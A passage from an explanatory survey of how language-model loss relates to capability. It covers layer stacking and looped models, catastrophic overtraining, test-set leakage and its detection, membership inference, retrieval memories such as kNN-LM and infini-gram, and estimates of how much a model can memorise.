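The scores are percentages from base models given a few examples. The stacked model with 2 billion parameters beat the ordinary model with 8 billion on maths problems, even though its loss was 0.085 higher than the stacked 8-billion model's. Stacking still helped after fine-tuning on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 5.3% to 10.4% at 2 billion parameters and from 12.3% to 15.2% at 8 billion.

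However, maths scores at this scale are noisy. An older form of stacking, which copies the last layers instead of the middle ones, scored 23.5% with one training schedule and 17.3% with another, even though the second schedule gave a lower loss. The advantage of copying the middle layers is more convincing because it appeared at all three sizes.

After stacking, the copied layers remained similar. This suggested a connection with looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens from the Pile. They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed blocks of layers to have similar weights.

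| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers, similar blocks | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The simple reasoning tasks included following a chain of assignments, such as finding d from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". The looped model, which stores only 12 layers, beat the 24-layer model on these tasks and on maths problems despite its worse perplexity. The model trained with a penalty to keep its blocks similar did better than the ordinary model at almost the same perplexity, but a weaker penalty lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5%.

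Saunshi and colleagues also plotted task scores against loss throughout training. For questions answered from memory, looped and ordinary models followed nearly the same line. For maths problems and questions about a passage, the looped models scored higher at the same loss. Loss was therefore a good guide to how much these models had memorised, but a poorer one to how well they could use information in the prompt.

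### When lower loss leads to a worse fine-tuned model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the better of two base models was sometimes worse after fine-tuning. They took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. Before this step, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on the science questions in ARC, which put it roughly level with a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

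Catastrophic overtraining happens when extra pretraining increases a model's sensitivity to changes in its weights faster than it improves the model. Suppose three successive checkpoints from one pretraining run have perplexities of 20, 18 and 17.5 on general text, and fine-tuning raises these by 1, 2 and 4. The fine-tuned models then have perplexities of 21, 20 and 21.5, so the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning has the highest afterwards.

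The OLMo versions came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. On four of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter models' perplexity on general web text after fine-tuning, even with the best learning rate for each task. Smaller updates could limit the damage, but the models sometimes learned the new task less well.

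By the formula above, a larger rise in loss after random noise indicates a sharper minimum, so longer training made these models sharper, whereas it made Liu and colleagues' models flatter. Springer and colleagues point out that the earlier models kept training after their loss had converged, which rarely happens when pretraining on web text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue more specifically, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, that reducing the learning rate during pretraining makes the model sharper, so it forgets more when fine-tuned.

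Other recent work suggests that developers can reduce the problem during pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, improved results after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a pretraining method meant to make the weights less sensitive to later updates, including on models of 60 million parameters.

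Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is not inevitable at the scales tested so far. They left reinforcement learning, which can add abilities without changing the pretraining loss, to future work.

### Does architecture matter once the data are fixed?

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that architecture barely changes the relation between general loss and task loss. The experiments differ in several ways:

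| Study | Parameters | Tested before or after fine-tuning | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2–730 million | After, or with a linear probe | Hidden structure of artificial text |
| Hu and colleagues | 13–135 million | Before | Grammar |
| Petty and colleagues | 41–374 million | After | New uses of familiar words |
| Saunshi and colleagues, stacking | 1–8 billion | Both | Maths, questions about a passage |
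| Saunshi and colleagues, looping | Up to 1 billion | Before | Maths, simple reasoning |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | Before | Maths, code |
| Springer and colleagues | 15 million–1 billion | After | Instructions, retained abilities |

The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues averaged over benchmarks that draw heavily on knowledge and common sense, and the looped models also followed the usual trend on questions answered from memory. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared Llama with Mamba, which did not involve reusing or copying layers. In the grammar experiments, the parse trees gave some models extra information, so the training data were not really the same. Model size and fine-tuning do not explain the conflict, since differences appeared in small and large models and both before and after fine-tuning.

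Stacking and Nexus are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that models with equal data and equal loss have equal capabilities. Both kept the data fixed and changed maths scores considerably while barely changing pretraining loss. The claim may still hold approximately for ordinary transformers trained in similar ways. It is riskier when a new method changes how layers share computation or which solution the optimizer finds, because the benefit may barely show up in the loss.

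## How does test text leak into training, and how much does it lower the score?

Leakage happens when the training data contain test text or near copies of it. This lowers the test loss without making the model any better at predicting new text.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) explains that, in the past, test designers usually chose both the training text and the test text, so they could keep the two separate. Developers now train on text from across the web, which may include any test that has ever been public.

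### How a small leak lowers the average

Bits-per-byte is an average over the whole test text, so memorised passages lower it in proportion to their length. If they make up a share f of the bytes,

measured score = (1 − f) × score on new text + f × score on memorised text

Suppose a model scores 1.0 bits-per-byte on text it hasn't seen, but it has memorised 5% of the test text and needs only 0.1 bits-per-byte there. Its measured score is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, which is 4.5% lower even though the model predicts new text no better. At four bytes per token, its perplexity falls from 16 to about 14.1. Another model that scored 0.97 without having seen any of the test text would predict new text better but rank second.

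The score returns to 1.0 only if the tester finds and removes all the memorised passages. Removing half of them would give 0.977.

### How copies reach the training data

The simplest way for test text to leak into training is as an exact copy. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set. A random split does not prevent this, because it puts copies of a common passage in both sets.

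Near duplicates differ in only a few words. Some come from templates, such as flight advertisements that are identical except for the places and dates. Others are news stories that several sites publish with small changes. RealNews, a collection of news articles, already excluded articles whose first 100 characters matched those of another article. That check missed a second copy of a Reuters story about motorcyclists because the copy opened with a photo caption.

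Websites also copy text from one another. WikiText-103 is a language-modelling test made of Wikipedia articles. For *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia before training. They still found most of the opening of one article, about the actor Daniel Radcliffe, in C4 with slightly different formatting.

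Quotations have the same effect on a smaller scale. A test document may be new as a whole but contain a law or a famous speech that many training documents also quote. Some genres consist largely of stock phrases. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) found that 16 samples (32%) in a translation test were contaminated. Thirteen were short medical instructions, such as "be drunk" and "be finely ground", which recur dozens of times in the training data.

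Finally, people republish benchmarks, and others bundle the questions into training collections. BAAI, the Beijing institute behind the Aquila2 models, found all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set in a collection of more than 2 million maths samples it had used for pretraining. A team it had often worked with had recommended the collection after routine checks for duplicates and quality, but had not searched it for the test questions. In another case, the builders of a logic test drew the test and some of the training data from the same pool, which they had assumed was reserved for testing. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 test questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

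### Duplicates in four standard datasets

Lee and colleagues searched four English datasets for exact matches of at least 50 tokens and for near-duplicate documents. They counted two documents as near duplicates if they shared most of their five-word sequences and turning one into the other took few enough edits.

| Dataset | Content | Validation examples with a near duplicate in training | Validation tokens in an exact match with training |
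|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews | News articles | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B | Wikipedia articles | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The exact search found almost nothing in LM1B because most of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

To see how much these duplicates mattered, Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of three existing models, each trained on the dataset in question.

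| Model | Dataset | All examples | Duplicated examples | Unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity on duplicated examples was less than half its perplexity on unique ones, but the duplicates had a much smaller effect on the overall score. When perplexity is converted to loss, the loss on all examples was lower than the loss on unique examples by 2.5% for Transformer-XL, 0.7% for GROVER-Base and 1.4% for GROVER-XL. The duplicates lowered the larger GROVER model's loss more than the smaller one's, so leakage slightly exaggerated the benefit of size.

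These comparisons could overstate the effect, because much duplicated text is boilerplate that is easy for any model to predict. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different models on the same test text. They trained models on the original C4 and on two versions with duplicates removed. All the models had similar perplexity on unique validation examples, but on examples with a near duplicate in the original training data, the models trained on the deduplicated versions had clearly higher perplexity.

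Removing duplicates also reduced copying. In freely generated text, more than 1% of the tokens from the largest model trained on the original C4 belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was roughly a tenth of that for models of the same size trained on cleaned data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which examined the same family of models, suggests that the cleaned data still contained some near copies, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some.

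### Scoring only the text that does not overlap

Borgeaud and colleagues built RETRO, a model that looks up similar passages in a database of text while it predicts. It can therefore copy leaked text directly instead of having to memorise it. To measure how much this helped, they recomputed bits-per-byte after filtering the test text:

1. They cut the test documents into chunks of up to 64 tokens.
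2. For each chunk, they found the ten most similar passages in the training data.
3. They found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of these passages, and divided its length by the length of the chunk. The result, r, is 0 for a chunk with nothing in common with these passages and 1 for a complete copy.
4. They chose a limit α and scored only the chunks with r no greater than α.

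In symbols,

bpb(α) = total bits for chunks with r ≤ α / total bytes in those chunks

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary score, and lowering α removes the most heavily copied chunks first. If a model benefits from leakage, its score improves as α rises.

On C4 and WikiText-103, both RETRO and ordinary transformers scored better as the overlap limit α rose, but RETRO improved faster. On Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries with no leakage by design, RETRO's advantage stayed constant. RETRO also outperformed ordinary transformers at the strictest limit, 12.5%, where a 64-token chunk can share a run of at most eight tokens with the training data. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage accounted for only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains.

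That fraction varied greatly between tests. On WikiText-103, the largest RETRO model had a perplexity of 2.22, compared with 10.65 for an ordinary transformer of similar size, so its loss was two-thirds lower. Borgeaud and colleagues also tested both models on Wikipedia articles that people had added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after the training data were collected. RETRO scored 0.61 bits-per-byte on these articles, only 6% lower than the ordinary model's 0.65. Both tests consist of Wikipedia articles, so most of the improvement on WikiText-103 probably came from copied passages.

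Even the strictest limit allows short matches. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) grouped tokens by how many in a row matched the passages RETRO had looked up. At the fifth matching token, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens that did not match. This overstates how reliable copying is, because a token counts as non-matching whenever the looked-up passage continues differently from the test text. But it suggests that RETRO can benefit from overlaps shorter than the eight tokens the filter allows.

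### What string matching misses

Searches for shared strings cannot find a test question that someone has reworded or translated. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained models on reworded test questions, and the models matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. String matching can also raise false alarms, for example when two different multiple-choice questions list the same options.

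Recent audits have found such rewording in real training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's models, describes problems from the maths benchmark MATH-500 that had been translated into Chinese. Some had also been changed to require a slightly different answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The reworded problems shared almost no strings with the originals. The developers removed them before training, but they could check only the candidates found by an earlier search, so they may have missed others.

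*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the training data for Soofi S, an open model, included reworded questions from GPQA, in English and in machine-translated German. Outsiders noticed them in the published dataset shortly after the model's release, and the developers withdrew the affected scores. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes models trained on a public collection whose author later removed 1,994 rows because they came from another benchmark's test set. The paper also reports that its check for leaked test questions compared only wording, so it could not detect paraphrases or translations.

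Leakage does not affect all models equally. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed the 175 overlapping logic questions, the results of different training set-ups changed by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. That is easily enough to change a ranking, although Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, concluded from models' answers to individual questions that such changes are uncommon. Both findings concern task scores rather than loss. A reworded copy of the test text should lower the loss less than an exact copy, since the test's wording is still new to the model, but it can make names, numbers and answers much easier to predict.

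### Using loss to detect leakage

Outsiders usually cannot search a private model's training data, but they can check whether its loss on test text is suspiciously low. *Skywork* (2023), a report on a Chinese–English model, did this with GSM8K, which has separate training and test questions. The researchers had GPT-4 write new questions in the same style, then measured each model's loss on the questions and worked answers in all three sets. A model that had seen none of the sets should have about the same loss on each. The table shows four of the 14 models, with losses in nats per token.

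| Model | Training questions | Test questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Each model is compared only with itself, so the models' different tokenizers don't matter. LLaMA2-13B shows no sign of having seen any of the questions. Qwen-14B had probably trained on the training questions or something very like them. The benchmark's rules allow this, but it makes comparisons with other models less fair. Qwen-14B's loss was also 0.11 lower on the test questions than on the new ones. That could indicate a small leak, but training on GSM8K's official questions might also have made their style more familiar to the model than the style of GPT-4's new questions. Aquila2-34B's gap of 0.51 is too large to explain this way, and BAAI found the test set in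 that model's pretraining data.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) used perplexity along with a stricter test of whether a model could exactly reproduce short runs of tokens at five points in a question. On the MATH benchmark, Aquila2-34B succeeded at four or more of the five points for 1,637 of 3,000 training questions but only 370 of 3,000 test questions. General familiarity with mathematics can explain low loss more easily than it can explain exact reproduction.

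### When low loss does not explain a high score

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, linked suspiciously low loss on a benchmark to suspiciously high scores on it. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems resembling those in GSM8K. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of five, succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k does not seem to be harder.

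Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If leakage was the cause, the models with the largest drops should also have found the old test unusually easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed

(1/c) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

for the GSM8K test questions, where c is the number of characters. This is bits-per-character with the sign reversed and in nats instead of bits. Each extra percentage point of drop went with a likelihood higher by 0.012 nats per character, so a drop of 8 points corresponds to a saving of about 0.14 bits per character.

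The relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between likelihood and drop. The paper's abstract gives this number as r², but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself, which would mean the two rankings share only about 13% of their variance. Likelihood is also an imperfect sign of exposure, since a model that is good at mathematics may predict the questions well without having seen them. *Skywork* allowed for this by including new questions in the comparison.

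Several models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest likelihood of any model and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their drops were similar. A model trained with reinforcement learning had one of the largest drops but a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which scored its reasoning during training, may have passed on information about correct solutions. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and hardly any drop. Their developers found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, but these did not noticeably raise the scores.

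Developers can also inflate a benchmark score without leaking any of its questions, so a search for leaked questions would not explain the gain. They can train on similar material or choose the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. *Skywork* reports that training an early version of its model on just 1 billion more tokens of science and maths material raised the model's GSM8K score from 6.9% to 40.7%, while its loss on English web pages worsened from 1.86 to 2.09.

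A model could still solve new problems even if test problems had leaked into its training data. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models may have learned to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones.

### Why loss rarely identifies a single document

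It is harder to decide whether a particular document was in the training data. Methods that try to do this are called membership inference attacks. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five of them on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. The simplest uses only the model's loss on the document. Another subtracts a second model's loss to allow for how difficult the text is.

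A method's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training document as more likely to be in the training data than a random unseen one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On a sample of the whole Pile, loss alone scored 0.513 for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, and the best method scored 0.558. Most methods stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues found two main reasons. Developers usually train on each document only about once, so each leaves little trace. Unseen documents also overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unseen code.

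Earlier studies had reported better results, but Duan and colleagues attribute many of these to when the documents were written. If the seen documents are from before 2023 and the unseen ones from after, a model may have higher loss on the later ones because they discuss new events. The method then detects when a text was written rather than whether the model trained on it. A difference in topic can mislead in the same way. The methods also classified a training document as unseen, with high confidence, after a tiny fraction of its tokens were changed.

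The methods would work well if seeing a document once greatly lowered a model's loss on it. Because they fail, a document that leaks once probably lowers the score only slightly for models of this size. The 0.1 bits-per-byte in the example above is more realistic for text that the model has seen many times. The methods worked better when models trained on the same text repeatedly, and slightly better on larger models, so much larger models may retain more from a single pass.

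Stronger methods detect training text better, but they need more compute or more text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to learn what losses to expect. The method worked on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC remained below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that detection becomes possible when testers combine evidence from many documents. Suppose that training lowers the loss on a document by 0.02 on average, while losses vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5. This effect is undetectable in one document, but with 10,000 seen and 10,000 unseen documents, the standard error of the difference in average loss is about 0.007, so a gap of 0.02 is detectable.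 The two groups must match in date, topic and style, because a larger sample also makes any mismatch between them easier to mistake for leakage.

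## Can memory lower the loss on text that did not leak?

Memory can lower the loss even when the training data contains no copy of the test text, because new documents reuse old material. A program written today may open with the same licence as thousands of earlier ones. Contracts repeat standard clauses, and a new biography mentions well-known cities, universities and operas. A model that has stored these strings and facts can predict them in a new document.

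Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how common such reuse is. They took the Pile's training text, about 360 billion tokens, and removed documents that largely repeated its test documents. For the median token in the validation documents, the six tokens before it had appeared in the same order somewhere in the training text.

To find out what storage does to the loss, researchers have added a separate memory to finished models and measured the difference.

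### Looking up similar contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built kNN-LM, which adds a lookup to a language model without any further training. The name refers to the k nearest neighbours it finds. It works like this:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. At each position, save the list of numbers (a vector) that represents the context inside the model, along with the token that came next.
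2. When predicting new text, compute the vector for the current context and find the 1,024 saved vectors closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight of exp(−d), where d is its distance from the current context. Add up the weights for each next token and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the model's own.

For a context x and a possible next token y, the mixture is

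p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

where λ is the weight on the lookup. On the Wikipedia test WikiText-103, 0.25 worked best.

One test article describes a singer's first operatic role, as Micaela in an opera by Bizet. The model alone gave the next word, "Carmen", a probability of 0.167. The saved contexts included a sentence about Mahler bringing Bizet's *Carmen* to a theatre, and the lookup gave the word a probability of 0.624. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.28, so the loss on that word falls from 2.6 bits to 1.8.

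Over the whole test, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, a 5% reduction in loss. Perplexity fell further, to 15.79, when the system also looked up earlier parts of the test document. The saved contexts came from the model's own training set, so the lookup gave the model better access to text it had already seen. The largest gains were on names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicated training sentences. One test sentence about the Gallipoli campaign was almost word for word in the training set, so part of the 5% comes from leakage.

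The lookup could also replace training on more text. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion had 15.17. Giving the first model a lookup over the 3 billion tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73.

kNN-LM does more than match strings, however. Mixing the model with an n-gram model, which only counts short sequences of tokens, improved perplexity by just 0.2. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer until it had memorised the whole training set, and mixing that in improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM on the same validation text. The lookup works because the original model has learned which contexts are alike, even when their wording differs. Its success therefore depends on both storage and generalisation.

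Better models gain less from memory. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), kNN-LM lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 from 14.84 to 12.55, but it lowered the perplexity of the 774-million-parameter version only from 10.56 to 9.76. The reduction in loss roughly halved, from 0.17 to 0.08 nats per token.

The average improvement also hides many predictions that get slightly worse. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that the lookup raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%. The average can still improve because the lookup adds at most 0.42 bits to the loss on a token, but can save several bits on a rare name. Even if the lookup gives the correct token no probability, the mixture keeps 75% of the model's original probability. The paper found no improvement when the model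 writes its own text, possibly because the many small errors offset the few large gains.

### Looking up exact matches

Infini-gram, the system built by Liu, Min and colleagues, compares the text itself instead of vectors. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the current context that also appears in a huge collection of text, then counts what came next each time:

p(y | x) = count(longest match followed by y) / count(longest match)

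In one collection of more than a trillion tokens, for example, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times and "Approach" follows every time, so the estimated probability of "Approach" is 1.

On text written by people, infini-gram gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for an older kind of n-gram model limited to the last four tokens of context. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, infini-gram was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" once the first letters had appeared. It was much worse at predicting which name would appear, a task that usually requires knowing a fact.

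Infini-gram often gives the correct token a probability of zero, so it has no finite perplexity when used alone. Liu, Min and colleagues mixed it with neural models using the same kind of formula as kNN-LM, and gave infini-gram more weight when the matched text had only one continuation in the collection it searched. The table shows perplexity on the Pile's test set, with infini-gram searching the cleaned Pile training text.

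| Model | Alone | With infini-gram | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 14.61 | 9.93 | 14% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 6% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 8% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 7% |

GPT-J improved even though it had trained on the Pile itself. When the lookup table also covered a second collection, RedPajama, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached a perplexity of 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter model did without the lookup table.

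Much of this gain disappeared on text that was certainly new. Liu, Min and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after both collections were complete. The simple mixture lowered the model's loss by 0% to 3%, depending on the month, compared with 12% on the Pile. A more elaborate method, which set the weight separately for each token, lowered it by 2% to 10%. Some of the difference may come from copies that the cleaning missed, since it removed a document only if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the test data. Some may also come from the Pile's code, patents and court opinions, which repeat themselves more than encyclopedia articles do, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

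### Better recall without better reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether kNN-LM's lower perplexity leads to better results on tasks. They added kNN-LM to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built one set of saved contexts from 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each set lowered perplexity on text of the same kind. For example, the first set lowered Llama-2's perplexity per word on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74.

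On nine simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the lookup usually helped a little. On tasks that required combining information, it mostly did not. These are the scores for Llama-2, in per cent:

| Task | Alone | With Wikipedia and news | With maths textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
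| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 |

Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, and a few scores rose, so the results are better evidence that the lookup failed to improve reasoning than that it made reasoning worse. Even textbooks full of worked problems did not help with maths problems.

Two of the errors suggest why. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*. The facts were in two separate paragraphs, and the lookup found only names from *Stargate*. Another question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked for the number of instruments. Without the lookup, the model correctly answered 11. The lookup found passages that ended in a number, including one about the completion time of a route, and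 the combined system answered 10. A lookup can supply a token that followed similar words before, but nobody had written down the answer to this sum.

To check whether poor search was the cause, Geng and colleagues added the test questions and answers to the saved contexts so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours.

| Task | Perplexity of answers, alone | With the answer supplied | Accuracy, alone | With the answer supplied |
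|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Recall improved greatly, so a memory that contains the right fact can be very useful. But on HotpotQA the system still got half the answers wrong, even though perplexity had fallen by 95%. The correct answer was only one of many neighbours, and wrong answers that fitted the wording could outweigh it. Geng and colleagues tested only fairly small memories and models, and they note that larger ones might do better.

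### Memory that becomes part of the model

kNN-LM changes only the final probabilities, so the rest of the network cannot do anything with what the lookup finds. Newer systems feed the stored information into the network during training.

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, counted sequences of up to six tokens across a whole pretraining collection. As a model processes text, their system looks up which tokens most often followed the current words and adds this information to the model's input. They trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. An ordinary model would have needed 46–89% more computing to match their loss on held-out text. The gain was generally smaller on the correct answers to 74 tasks, where an ordinary model would have needed 6–56% more computing to match their loss.

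In a larger experiment, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model Engram, a table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. They compared it with a model that had no table but had the same 27 billion parameters and used the same amount of computing. The model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on the exam questions in MMLU, where stored knowledge should help. Surprisingly, it gained even more on BBH, 5.0 points, and it gained 2.2 on GSM8K.

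Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing several of the network's early layers for other work. An ordinary transformer uses those layers to recognise that a group of tokens forms a familiar name, but a table can supply this information directly. Their measurements of the network's internal states support this explanation. But the table could not replace the rest of the network. In smaller experiments, loss was lowest when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and rose again when its share was much larger.

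So the same kind of stored information can improve reasoning or leave it unchanged, depending on how the network uses it. A fall in loss on ordinary text looks much the same in both cases.

### How much can a model store?

An ordinary model keeps its memory in its weights, where nobody can simply switch it off. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, proposed a way to measure it. They call what a model knows about a particular text "unintended memorisation" and what it knows about text in general "generalisation". To separate them, they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge:

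memorised bits = log₂ [max(p_model, p_ref) / p_ref]

Here p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give the whole text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a text and the tested model needs 150, the tested model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the tested model needs 200 or more, it has memorised nothing by this measure. A model that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may not have memorised it, because a reference model that can do arithmetic would predict the answer too.

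To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which amounts to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. The models stored small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could therefore hold about 35,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

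They then trained models on carefully deduplicated web pages. With little data, the models mostly memorised individual passages. Test loss rose as the amount of data approached the models' capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately must store what the passages have in common. With enough data, the models could still complete some training passages word for word from the first 32 tokens, but they could do this just as often for unseen passages.

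Large models are far beyond this point. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so memorising individual documents can do little to lower its average loss.

The method separates what is specific to one text from what many texts share, but much of what they share may also be memorised rather than worked out by reasoning. A licence that appears in thousands of files is easy for the reference model to predict too, so the method counts memorising it as generalisation. The same goes for a fact that many documents repeat.

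Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how much factual information models store. They invented up to 20 million people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, and trained models on their biographies. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. Models stored about 2 bits of these facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

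The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit that helps to reproduce a random sequence, including the order of its tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and facts, and most of their biographies expressed the same fact in many ways. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates into a range of 2–4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends heavily on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and finds a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter.

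Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge by adding up the loss on the names and facts alone, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" affects the average loss but contains no useful fact. In earlier work, they found that a model trained on a single fixed wording of each biography could memorise the words yet be almost unable to answer questions about the person. Low loss on a fact in its familiar wording therefore does not guarantee that the model can use the fact elsewhere.

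### Is storing facts a kind of generalisation?

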